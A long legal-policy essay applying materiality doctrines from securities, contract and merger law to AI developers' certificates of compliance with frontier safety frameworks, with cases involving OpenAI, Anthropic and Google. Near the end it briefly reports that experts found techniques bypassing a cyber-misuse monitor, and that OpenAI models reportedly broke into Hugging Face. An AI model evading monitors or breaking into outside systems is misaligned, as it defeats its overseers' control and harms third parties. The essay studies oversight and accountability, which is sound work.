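In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework requires a working filter against biological misuse on every interface before release. Two days before launch, the safety lead reports that the filter fails on requests in Portuguese and marks the finding "unresolved". A programme manager expects a quick fix and leaves the finding out of the chief executive's two-page summary, which states that all required mitigations are in place. The chief executive signs the certificate, and the model goes on sale with the fault.

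If the fault is material, the certificate is false. If the transparency report repeats the summary, the omission probably makes that report misleading too. For a material fault, the table shows how the chief executive's conduct might affect the result, assuming the false statement is in the transparency report and concerns something the report must cover.

| What the chief executive did | State of mind | Likely result in California | Likely result under the FRONTIER Act |
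|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the safety team for open findings and received a log from which someone had deleted this one | Honest mistake | Good case for the exemption | No knowing falsehood by the executive |
| Read the summary and asked nothing | Negligence, if a careful executive would have asked | Good faith, but probably not reasonable | Probably outside the ban |
| Heard there was "something in biology" and chose not to ask | Deliberate ignorance or recklessness | Exemption very unlikely | Depends on how courts read "knowingly" |
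| Read the original finding and signed | Knowledge | No exemption | Within the ban |

The developer's own position is harder to predict, because both bans apply to the company rather than to the signer. The safety lead and the programme manager knew about the fault, even if the chief executive did not. Courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to the company, but they have disagreed on how this applies where the law requires a dishonest state of mind. A company could not safely assume that keeping its chief executive uninformed would protect it.

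The safety lead has done nothing wrong so far, and could have prevented the false certificate if someone had shown them the final summary. Before signing, the chief executive should send the summary to everyone whose findings it covers and ask whether it leaves out anything they reported. This takes about an hour and needs no knowledge of biology. The executive should also receive the full list of unresolved findings, in the words of the people who reported them, because a programme manager under pressure to launch has a reason to treat a serious problem as nearly fixed.

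If the safety lead spots the omission after release, California gives them another way to report it. The bill the committee analysed required large developers to let safety staff report violations anonymously inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. It also protected staff who went to the attorney general. A careful signer would ask whether any such reports were open, without trying to find out who made them.

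Once the chief executive learns about the fault, they can no longer repeat the claim of compliance in good faith, for example to a customer. The original certificate may still have been an honest mistake, since the test in *SuperValu* is what the speaker believed at the time. The air permit rule requires an applicant who becomes aware of an error to correct it promptly. A law on AI certificates should include the same duty, because people may go on relying on a certificate for as long as the model is on sale.

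## What does "materially" mean in law?

In the case of the faulty Portuguese filter, the words "materially complied" in the chief executive's certificate were false only if the fault was material. If the fault was trivial, it would hardly matter what the chief executive knew. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act has an officer certify material compliance, so neither explains what that would mean, and a court would have to look to older law.

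Courts ask whether a company's misleading statement would matter to the person relying on it. For a broken promise or a partly met legal requirement, they ask whether the failure was significant, given the requirement's purpose. An officer who writes "materially complied" is making a claim about how serious the company's failures were, so cases on broken promises are the better guide to whether the claim is true. Cases on misleading statements are more useful for deciding whether a false certificate would break a law like California's, which bans only materially false or misleading statements.

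### The reasonable shareholder

The best-known test of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). *Materiality in Review* (2024), a survey of securities law by the law firm Bracewell, still calls it the seminal case.

National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries from its founder's family and put five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. It then proposed to buy TSC's assets with its own shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a statement recommending the deal.

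Northway, a shareholder, complained that the statement left out important facts. It did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. It also reported an investment bank's view that the deal offered a substantial premium, but omitted that the bank valued the warrants at about $3.50 each when their market price was $5.25. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%.

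The appeals court ruled for Northway because a reasonable shareholder "might" have considered these facts important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low. It asked instead whether there was a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the missing fact important when deciding how to vote. The fact does not have to change anyone's vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information that shareholders have.

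On that test, Northway could not win without a trial. The statement had prominently disclosed the 34% stake and the five nominees, so reasonable people could disagree about how much the chairmanship added. At share prices from a month earlier, when the companies set the terms, the premium was 14% even with the warrants valued at $3.50. The Court added that if the companies had hidden the stake and the nominees, the omission would indisputably have been material.

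The Court worried that managers who feared liability for every small omission would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". But it also wanted to resolve doubts about importance in the shareholders' favour, partly because management controls what the statement contains. That reason applies more strongly to an AI developer, which would write both the certificate and the framework it covers.

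It is harder to say who would take the shareholder's place. A regulator might read the certificate to decide whether to investigate, a customer to decide whether to buy, and the developer's board to decide whether to approve the launch. These readers would care about different things. A bank buying a coding assistant may not care whether the biology filter works in Portuguese. The regulator is probably the best choice, because it acts for the people a catastrophe would harm, most of whom will never see the certificate. A law could avoid the argument by naming the intended reader.

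The total mix idea also helps a developer that has disclosed a problem elsewhere. Leaving a missed evaluation out of the certificate might mislead nobody if the system card describes it on the first page. A court could well decide otherwise if the only mention is in an appendix, since the disclosures in *TSC* counted partly because they were prominent.

### Unlikely events and small samples

A shareholder voting on a merger mostly needs facts about the present, but frontier AI frameworks deal with disasters that will probably not happen. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) is more useful for such unlikely events.

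Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks, although it was talking to Combustion Engineering, which then bought it. Shareholders who had sold after the denials sued because they had missed the higher price. Basic argued that merger talks cannot be material until the companies have agreed on the price and structure of the deal.

The Supreme Court rejected this cut-off. It adopted the *TSC* test for public statements of this kind and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on weighing its probability against its magnitude. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the test.

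This matters for AI because a lapse with a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths has the same expected toll, 100 deaths, as one certain to contribute to 100. The Court did not require this calculation, and nobody could estimate that probability with much confidence. But under the Court's approach, an officer could not dismiss a lapse just because it would probably cause no harm.

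If a large enough possible harm made every lapse material, the "might" standard that the Court rejected in *TSC* would return. Considering how much the lapse changed the probability of harm avoids this problem. Completing a model's evaluation report three days late would barely raise the probability of a catastrophe, while disabling a safeguard against biological misuse might raise it considerably.

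*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned weak evidence of harm. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in most of its revenue. Doctors and users had reported that some people lost their sense of smell after taking it. The company told investors to expect strong growth and dismissed the reports as unfounded. When investors sued, Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant.

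The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and let the case go ahead. Doctors and regulators often act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor might care about it too. But the Court did not make every complaint material. Whether a complaint is material depends largely on who made it, what it contained and what else was known.

Here the investor's equivalent would again be the regulator, or perhaps the safety committee that approves a release. Evidence about AI models is often sparse, such as the single answer from a helpful-only model that earned full marks from SecureBio. After *Matrixx*, arguing that one answer is not statistically significant would be a poor defence. The developer would do better to explain why SecureBio's doubts about the method made the answer less worrying.

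### Percentages

Accountants have long used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5%, usually of net income, is immaterial. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, published in 1999, accepts the rule as a first step but warns companies and auditors against relying on it alone.

A smaller error could still be material if it turned a loss into a profit, hid a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, or made the company appear to comply with a loan agreement or a regulation. It could also be material if it increased the managers' pay or concealed something unlawful. The bulletin is staff guidance and does not bind courts, but it follows the reasoning in *TSC* and protects the same reasonable investor.

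A percentage would be even less useful for an AI framework than for net income, because net income is a single quantity and a framework might contain 200 commitments of very unequal importance. A developer that met 195 of them could report 97.5% compliance, but the five it missed might include the filter that stops people from getting help with a biological weapon. A small error in a test score also matters much more if it moves the model across a capability threshold, which closely parallels the bulletin's example of a loss turned into a profit.

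### What the government lets pass

*Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), like *SuperValu*, arose under the False Claims Act. A teenager covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic in Massachusetts. Her parents learned that few of the staff who had treated her were properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes that implied qualified staff had provided the care.

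The Supreme Court held that such bills could be misleading half-truths, but that the parents also had to prove the missing qualifications were material to the government's decision to pay. The Court called this standard demanding. The government cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment, and minor or insubstantial violations are not material.

The Court said that if the government pays a claim in full while actually knowing that a requirement was violated, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A company's knowledge that the government usually refuses to pay claims involving such a violation is evidence that the requirement was material. The Court sent the case back, and the appeals court allowed the parents' suit to continue.

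If the test were applied to a certificate, the relevant reader would be the regulator, and its record would be evidence of what it considers important. New York has repeatedly imposed penalties over missing multi-factor authentication, so a bank there would have difficulty calling that control immaterial. The regulators of frontier AI have hardly any record yet, so the test would give little guidance in the early years.

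Treating a regulator's tolerance as evidence that a violation was unimportant could also give bad guidance later. A regulator might ignore a violation because it has six staff and forty reports to read, and a developer would then cite the silence as proof. The inference is stronger for Medicaid because paying a claim is a decision, whereas a regulator that receives a certificate and does nothing may not have decided anything. It would be reasonable to count the regulator's tolerance only if it had examined the violation and said in writing that it did not object.

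### "In all material respects"

Merger agreements come closest to the wording of the certificate. The company being sold makes many statements about itself, often including one that it complies with the law in all material respects, and promises to behave in certain ways until the sale closes. If the statements are wrong or the company breaks its promises, the buyer may try to cancel the deal. Many of these disputes go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, a specialist business court.

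Most agreements also contain a much higher threshold, the "material adverse effect", which is roughly severe and lasting harm to the company. In *Frontier Oil v. Holly* (2005), two oil refiners had agreed to merge before lawsuits over an oil site beside a Beverly Hills school threatened Frontier. Holly failed to prove that the lawsuits would have a material adverse effect on Frontier. The court treated "material" by itself as a separate, lower standard and used the test from *TSC* to define it.

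*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (Laster, 2018) applied a similar standard to a company's conduct. Fresenius, a German healthcare group, agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, a maker of generic drugs. Akorn's sales then collapsed. Anonymous letters accused it of breaking quality rules, and investigators hired by Fresenius found serious and pervasive problems with the integrity of its data. Akorn also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a misleading presentation about these problems.

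Laster ruled that Fresenius could terminate its agreement with Akorn, partly because Akorn had not kept its promise to carry on business in the ordinary way "in all material respects". He read that phrase to mean that a failure breaks the promise only if it is significant in the context of the contract, though it need not be serious enough to release the other side under general contract law.

The case also includes an example of an immaterial failure. Fresenius had promised to do everything necessary to get approval from the competition authorities. For about a week in February 2018, it pursued a strategy that broke this promise, but it then changed course and was close to getting approval when it ended the deal. Laster called this a technical breach and held that it was not material. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in December (*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*, 2018),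 but did not necessarily endorse his reading of "in all material respects".

Bouchard (2019) decided a harder case in *Channel MedSystems, Inc. v. Boston Scientific Corp., et al*. Channel was a start-up with one product, a device that treats heavy menstrual bleeding with cold. In November 2017, Boston Scientific agreed to buy the part of Channel it did not own for up to $275 million, provided the FDA approved the device. Eight weeks later, Channel discovered that its head of quality had been stealing from the company and had falsified documents as part of the fraud. The thefts were eventually found to total about $2.6 million. Six of the roughly 138 test reports that Channel had sent to the FDA contained false information.

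Channel had stated in the agreement that it was "in material compliance" with healthcare laws. Before considering materiality, Bouchard worked out which laws applied. Because the device was still in clinical trials, Channel was exempt from most of the FDA's quality rules and had to follow only the ones on controlling and documenting the design. An AI officer should likewise first work out which of the framework's requirements apply, since failing to do something the framework did not require is not a departure from it.

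Channel argued that six reports were too few to matter and that its own investigation had confirmed their conclusions. Bouchard rejected both arguments, though he called the question close. He reasoned that even a single falsified report might be material, depending on the circumstances. And even if every conclusion was correct, false records could endanger the FDA's approval, and a reasonable buyer would want to know about that risk.

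Six reports out of 138 is just over 4%, so the accountants' rule of thumb would have pointed the other way.

Channel's engineers had also kept thin records of why they changed the design. Bouchard would have considered this insignificant on its own, but he counted it together with the falsified reports. His reasoning supports keeping even trivial entries in a log of exceptions. He found no evidence against Channel's statement that its products had no material defects, and he did not infer defects from the bad records.

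Boston Scientific still had to buy Channel because it could not show that the inaccuracies would have a material adverse effect. The FDA had accepted Channel's plan to repair the damage before Boston Scientific pulled out, and approved the device in March 2019. Channel's compliance was therefore materially deficient even though the consequences were fairly mild.

The relevant reader in these cases is the buyer, who pays the price and can negotiate the contract. For an AI framework, the reader might be a government agency or large company that relies on the certificate when deciding whether to use a model. The public has no such choice, which is a reason for the regulator to judge what is significant on the public's behalf.

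Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Court Rejects Material Adverse Effect Termination of Merger* notes that the *Channel* court took its standard of materiality from federal securities law. Laster had already remarked that it is odd to use a disclosure test to measure compliance. This is tolerable in a merger because the buyer both relies on the statements and suffers if they are wrong. The people who read an AI certificate are usually not the people harmed if it is wrong, so a court that borrowed the Delaware test would have to decide whose view of what is significant to adopt.

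The merger cases also show the risk of counting materiality twice. The agreement in *Akorn* had a clause, known as a "materiality scrape", that removed the word "material" from the individual statements about regulatory compliance and measured the overall result against a single threshold. The same problem arises with AI frameworks. OpenAI commits to update its model report if the basis for accepting a risk is materially undermined. An officer certifying material compliance could disregard any change that did not materially undermine that basis, and could also disregard a failure to update the report after a change that did, by judging the failure immaterial. The officer should at least record the two judgements separately.

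### Broken contracts and near misses

A material breach of contract is more serious than a failure to comply in all material respects, because it can release the other side from its own obligations. Section 241 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, lists five things for courts to weigh:

- how much of the expected benefit the injured party loses;
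- how far money can compensate for the loss;
- how much the party that failed would forfeit if the contract ended;
- how likely that party is to put things right;
- whether it behaved in good faith.

A standard example of how these factors apply is a builder who finishes a house with a minor defect. The owner has nearly everything they were promised and can deduct the cost of a repair from the price, while the builder would lose a great deal by going unpaid. The breach is probably immaterial, unless the builder caused the defect deliberately.

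A frontier AI framework is not normally a contract with the public, but the public would be the natural injured party. It expects the framework to protect it, and a missing safeguard reduces that protection whether or not anyone exploits the gap. Money is a poor remedy for mass deaths, so a serious lapse is more likely to be material than the same lapse in a building contract. The developer also has less to forfeit than the builder, because it can usually fix the problem and release the model a few weeks later.

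California courts have a related doctrine, called substantial compliance, for people who almost comply with a statute. *Stasher v. Harger-Haldeman* (1962) involved a statute that prescribed the form of contracts for selling cars on credit. The California Supreme Court defined substantial compliance as actual compliance with the substance essential to every reasonable objective of the statute. If a party has done that much, courts should overlook technical deviations.

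The word "every" makes this stricter than it sounds. The law in *Stasher* protected car buyers, and a dealer could not excuse hiding the interest rate by pointing out that the rest of the contract was clear. SB 53 protects the people a catastrophe might harm, but it also aims to keep the public and the state informed. A developer that had excellent safeguards but concealed how it tested them would meet the first objective and fail the second.

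Courts might also apply the doctrine to SB 53 itself. A developer that finished an evaluation three days late could ask a court to treat that as substantial compliance. California courts do not always agree, especially where the legislature wanted exact compliance, so an officer cannot count on this argument.

### Where the tests would disagree

The tests compare as follows if a court applied them to an AI framework.

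| Test | Original reader or beneficiary | Likely equivalent for an AI framework | What makes a lapse material |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TSC* | Shareholder deciding how to vote | Regulator, customer or board, depending on the decision | It would significantly alter the total mix of information |
| *Basic* | Investor weighing a possible merger | Regulator weighing a possible catastrophe | Probability and magnitude, taken together |
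| *Matrixx* | Investor reading early reports of harm | Regulator or safety committee | Source, content and context, even without statistical significance |
| Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 | Investor reading accounts | Regulator reading a compliance record | Size together with qualitative factors, such as crossing a threshold |
| *Escobar* | Government paying a claim | Agency that receives the certificate | Whether the government acts on violations it knows about |
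| *Akorn* and *Channel* | Buyer of a company | Agency or company relying on the certificate | Significance in the context of the agreement |
| Restatement section 241 | Other party to a contract | The public | Lost benefit, compensation, forfeiture, cure and good faith |
| *Stasher* | Car buyer | The people and public bodies the statute protects | Failure on the substance of any reasonable objective |

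The tests would often give the same result. A developer that releases a model without any of the required safeguards against biological misuse would fail all of them, unless the regulator has knowingly accepted the omission. If the only lapse is a typing error in an appendix, the developer would pass every test.

*Stasher* and *Channel* are more likely to lead to different results when a false record makes no practical difference. If an evaluator invents the results of a safety test, and colleagues later run it properly and get the same result, the developer could argue under *Stasher* that it has now delivered everything of substance. Under *Channel*, the invented record could still be material because it gives readers a reason to doubt the other records. The *Channel* approach suits a certificate better, since an officer who cannot rerun the tests depends on honest records.

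*Escobar* and *Stasher* would also differ on violations that the regulator knows about and tolerates. If a developer told the regulator every year that one kind of evaluation had finished late, and the regulator knowingly let it pass, that would weigh towards calling the delay immaterial under *Escobar*. A court following *Stasher* would look at the purpose of the deadline, and the regulator's tolerance would not settle the matter. *Escobar* might fit the question of whether anyone was misled, but it is a weak guide to whether the developer complied.

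Repairs are another source of disagreement. Under section 241, a prompt repair counts in the developer's favour, and Fresenius benefited from reversing its strategy within about a week. But a certificate is a statement of fact as of a particular date. In *Channel*, Bouchard judged the company's statements as of the day it signed the agreement. The FDA's later approval helped show there was no material adverse effect but did not make the statements true. If an officer certifies compliance on Monday and staff repair an existing material fault on Wednesday, the certificate was still false when it was made, though the repair may reduce the penalty.

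The standard in *Akorn* and *Channel* seems the best starting point for deciding whether "materially complied" is true. It excludes technical failures but doesn't require a disaster before a failure counts as material, and *Basic* offers a way to handle rare and very large harms. A court would still have to replace the buyer in that standard with somebody who represents the public.

### "Materially" and "substantially"

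The compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act would report whether a developer had "substantially complied". Accountants' practice gives little support for reading that phrase as a looser standard than "materially complied".

Under American professional standards, accountants who examine whether an organisation has followed specified requirements give an opinion on whether it complied "in all material respects". To judge materiality, they consider the nature of the requirements, how and how often the organisation broke them, and what the report's readers need. A percentage of income would not help with the many requirements that have no dollar value.

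Under the standards for audits of government programmes, noncompliance is material if it is significant in amount or in kind, alone or combined with other failures. In *Channel*, too, a flaw that was insignificant alone counted towards the total. An accountant therefore has to consider failures together as well as individually.

Auditors do sometimes report on "substantial" compliance. Since 1996, a federal law has required them to report whether large agencies' financial systems comply substantially with federal requirements. But the ordinary meanings of "substantial" and "material" don't make either word clearly stricter than the other. *Stasher* shows that "substantial" can be quite strict, and *Akorn* shows that "material" can excuse a real breach.

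The FRONTIER Act uses "material," "substantial" and "significant" in closely related senses. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "material modification" of a framework as a significant change to it, including a significant change in how the developer assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk under it. The text also uses "significant change" to define a "substantial modification" of a model.

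The two phrases probably differ in scope. "Substantially complied" describes the developer's record as a whole, while "material deviations" are individual failures. A certificate that uses the phrase "materially complied" could mean either, so it should state whether each commitment has to pass separately. A court might still read one phrase as stricter than the other, because judges often presume that a legislature chose different words for a reason.

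The House text also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing approaches. Unless a regulation provided otherwise, they would probably apply their usual idea of materiality. They would have to explain "any deviation" and the reason for it. That phrase could be read to include minor deviations, but it appears in a clause about material ones and may refer only to those.

The definitions section does not define a material deviation. One way to fill the gap is to borrow from the definition of a material modification and treat the deviation as if the developer had written it into the framework. If a developer skips a required test, the equivalent amendment would delete the test. If that amendment would be significant enough to need a published justification, the deviation is probably material too. The analogy is imperfect, since skipping a test once does less than abolishing it for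 every future model, but it would stop a developer from avoiding the justification requirement by quietly deviating from the framework instead of amending it.

Elsewhere the bill has a more direct standard, under which the Under Secretary would revoke a verification organisation's licence if the organisation failed to follow its own plan in a way that "materially impairs its ability to fulfill its responsibilities". A similar rule for developers would make a deviation material if it seriously weakened the framework's ability to assess or reduce catastrophic risk. This is close to the purpose-based approach in *Stasher*, and easier to apply than a test that refers only to significance.

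The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for material modifications, but the bill doesn't require criteria for deviations. Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as narrow, so a developer might challenge a regulation that defined deviations. Without such a regulation, each auditor would have to choose a definition, and two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same missed test.

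## Which departures from a framework would count as material?

Suppose two developers each have a framework with 120 obligations that apply before release, and each has met 117, or 97.5%. The first developer posted three documents on its website two days late. The second posted two documents late and never ran its only test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

An officer at the first company could certify material compliance without much worry, but an officer at the second could not, because nobody there knows whether the model needs safeguards against biological misuse. Finding that out is one of the framework's main purposes. The percentages match only because a web posting and a weapons test each count as one obligation. The second company could raise its score above 99% without doing any more safety work, by splitting the duties it had met into separate lines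 until the total reached 400.

### What makes a lapse serious

Courts usually judge how serious a broken promise is by the promise's purpose. A frontier AI framework is meant to limit catastrophic risk, so the most serious lapses are in obligations that detect or reduce that risk. Late paperwork usually matters less, but there are exceptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Failing to post that acknowledgment would be serious because it is one of the conditions for weakening the safeguards.

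A lapse also matters more if it could have changed the decision to release the model. Suppose the second developer's biologists would have estimated a 10% chance that the model would score above the threshold. By skipping the test, the company accepted a 10% chance of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required. The lapse was material on the day the officer signed, even if the model scores well below the threshold in a test run a month later.

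Some gaps in testing could not have hidden anything important. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the system card for a coding model of the same name that OpenAI released in February 2026, reports that technical problems kept the company from running six of the 40 tasks in a test of breaking into web applications. The model scored 90% on the other 34, so its score on the full test would have been between 76.5% and 91.5%, depending on how it did on the missing six. OpenAI was already treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and six tasks of this kind could hardly have shown that it was Critical. The framework also does not name this test, so running only part of it may not have been a departure.

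A gap can be less serious if a second safeguard would have stopped the same harm. If the developer that skipped the biology test had switched on full biological safeguards, the omission would have mattered much less. But a second safeguard adds little protection if it fails on the same requests as the first, so the officer should ask whether anyone tested the two together.

The duration of a departure matters because exposure grows with time. On a service that handles a million requests a day, a misuse filter that stops working for 20 minutes misses about 14,000 requests, while one that stops for six weeks misses 42 million. Before release, duration matters mainly for the security of the model weights and for internal use, because there are no public requests to miss.

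A fourth late evaluation may do no more harm than the earlier ones, but it suggests that staff don't treat the deadline as binding, and the officer should expect other deadlines to slip too. Concealment, such as the false record in *Channel*, also casts doubt on the rest of the evidence.

Developers can fix many lapses before launch, for example by postponing the release to run a missed test. But if they leave the weights unprotected for a time, protecting them later doesn't fix the lapse, because someone might already have copied them.

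A departure's link to a catastrophic risk and its possible effect on the release decision should probably matter most. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act lists factors like these, so a court or regulator might weigh them differently.

### How small defects add up

An officer who assesses each exception separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose a model scores 70% on a biology test with a threshold of 80%, and the log of exceptions has three entries for that test:

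- Staff used a simple prompting method, which could have cost the model up to 4 points.
- They tested a checkpoint from two weeks before the final one, which could have cost up to 5 points.
- They left out some questions for technical reasons, which could have cost up to 3 points.

None of these lapses could close the 10-point gap alone, but if their effects add up, they could put the model at 82%, above the threshold. Three lapses of the same size in three different tests, each with a 10-point margin, would not change any conclusion. Staff should therefore group log entries by the conclusion they affect, not just by the team responsible.

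Anthropic's review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy describes several lapses that affected one conclusion, that its models were below the thresholds for stricter safeguards. The company finished one set of evaluations three days late, left out some standard techniques, and replaced some placeholder evaluations when its policy was unclear about how and where to record such changes. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains that Anthropic judged the risk minimal because it had used the three days to improve the evaluations, it considered the new evaluations more accurate than the placeholders, and the results still showed that its models were far enough from the thresholds.

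The delay was immaterial on almost any view. Whether the missing techniques mattered depends on how far Anthropic's models were below the thresholds. Anthropic thought the techniques might have drawn out slightly better performance, so if the models were far below the thresholds, even all the lapses together would not have changed the conclusion. The announcement gives no figures for the margin or the likely improvement. Anthropic clearly fell short of the letter of its policy, because it reported this itself. The claim that the shortfalls were immaterial is an inference that rests mostly on Anthropic's own judgement, though the company's openness counts in its favour.

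### GPT-5.3-Codex and the ambiguous clause

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days of its release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required and had therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

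The Preparedness Framework sets out the cybersecurity rules in a table. One column defines the High threshold. The next describes the risk, including that a model could bypass OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means roughly that a model can carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. A third column lists what OpenAI must do, including to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, but does not mention autonomy.

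The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone triggered the requirement. OpenAI had already written in the system card that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

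OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the clause. The safeguards protect against a model that escapes control by itself, and a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to manage this. But the wording favours the Midas Project's reading. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous, as did a review of the model, *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex is also good at coding*.

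Another passage in the framework counts against OpenAI. It lists claims that the company might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that demonstrating a lack of autonomy was a way to meet the requirement, rather than a reason the requirement did not apply.

The two readings would lead to different work. On the stricter one, OpenAI had to compile a case that the model was safe to use internally, which could rely on the model's lack of autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy, and the system card has evidence for and against that lack of autonomy. Irregular, the security firm that later tested Astra, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one test of multi-stage attacks. But the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation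 found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research also warned that the model's stronger sabotage skills may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex is also good at coding* adds that OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, and that it should have been equally cautious about autonomy. This is a good argument, but the framework sets no High threshold for long-range autonomy and treats it as a subject for further research.

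If the stricter reading is right, the departure was probably material. The missing safeguards concerned loss of control, and OpenAI did not claim that anything else fully covered the gap. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. However, the monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment, which weighs against materiality. If OpenAI's reading is right, it did not depart from the framework at all. The word "materially" would therefore have been little help to an officer certifying this release, because the answer depended on what the clause required.

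It is well established that OpenAI rated the model High, that the list of requirements has no condition about autonomy, and that the monitoring fell short of what a Safeguards Report would need. The conclusion that OpenAI broke its framework is an inference, though the wording supports it fairly strongly. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked.

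OpenAI published its interpretation alongside the model, before the Midas Project accused it. This would help OpenAI under *SuperValu*, which makes a company's belief at the time relevant. But OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, so a court would want to know whether anyone at the company held the narrower view before the model reached High.

An officer who wanted to sign could have written the interpretation into the certificate and added that the safeguards were not in place. Readers who preferred the stricter interpretation would have known that OpenAI had not met it. A clarification before testing began would have been even better.

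### Borrowed and unfinished tests

Developers sometimes rely on tests of an earlier model. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder reasoning. It scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies.

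Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model.

The jump in the score is well established and is almost certainly a material increase in performance. It is less clear whether Google departed materially from its framework. ARC-AGI-2 measures reasoning, not the ability to cause a catastrophe. If the further evaluations covered every risk in the framework, Google may have done the testing and failed only to publish it. Otherwise, Google released a much stronger model on the basis of tests of a weaker one, which would probably be a material departure whichever model Deep Think ran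 on.

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex has a milder example. Experts spent more than 3,500 hours trying to get past a monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests and answers, but the monitor was guarding earlier models at the time. OpenAI thought a newer model could change some results, though probably not significantly. This seems reasonable because the monitor checks requests and answers independently of the model. The experts found six techniques that worked on all six sample requests they were given, so the testing could hardly have made the monitor look stronger than it was.

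Third-party evaluations also end early. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how easy Astra is to monitor during long tasks. This was not a departure from the Preparedness Framework, because the framework's promise of outside testing is worded so loosely that it did not require OpenAI to wait for the tests to finish.

The answer would be different if a framework promised that an outside body would finish testing before release. An unfinished test would then probably be material if no other test covered the same risk, and immaterial if only a few repeat runs remained. The officer would have to ask the evaluator which was the case, because a developer that wants to launch is a poor judge of how much the missing work matters.

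### When the framework changes first

A developer can avoid a departure by amending the framework before the obligation falls due. OpenAI dated version 2 of its Preparedness Framework 15 April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. The new version dropped persuasion from the risks it covered and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research. An officer certifying o3 under version 2 would therefore not have needed to check persuasion tests. Anthropic also amended its framework late, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) taking effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4.

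The dates are well established, but they are weak evidence. They do not show that either model would have failed under the older version, and a company might well finish a revision before a major release because that is when it needs the new rules. OpenAI also gave reasons for its changes, including that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and needed solutions across society.

Even so, a reader of the certificate would want to know about a late change. The certificate could list every amendment from the 90 days before release and state whether the model would have complied with the earlier version. This would take little work and would leave the company free to improve its framework. It would also give the company a reason to keep unrelated changes out of those 90 days. The list would often have entries, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which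 took effect on 8 July, was the company's fifth version in under five months.

An officer has to judge conduct by the rules in force when the duty fell due, not by later amendments. This is a problem for OpenAI's clause on Critical models. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. That standard is left to be written later, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

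The clause came into dispute in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Calvin said a model involved looked "awfully like" it had met the Critical criteria, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). That argument was about what the model could do, and the parties could have it even if they agreed on what the clause said.

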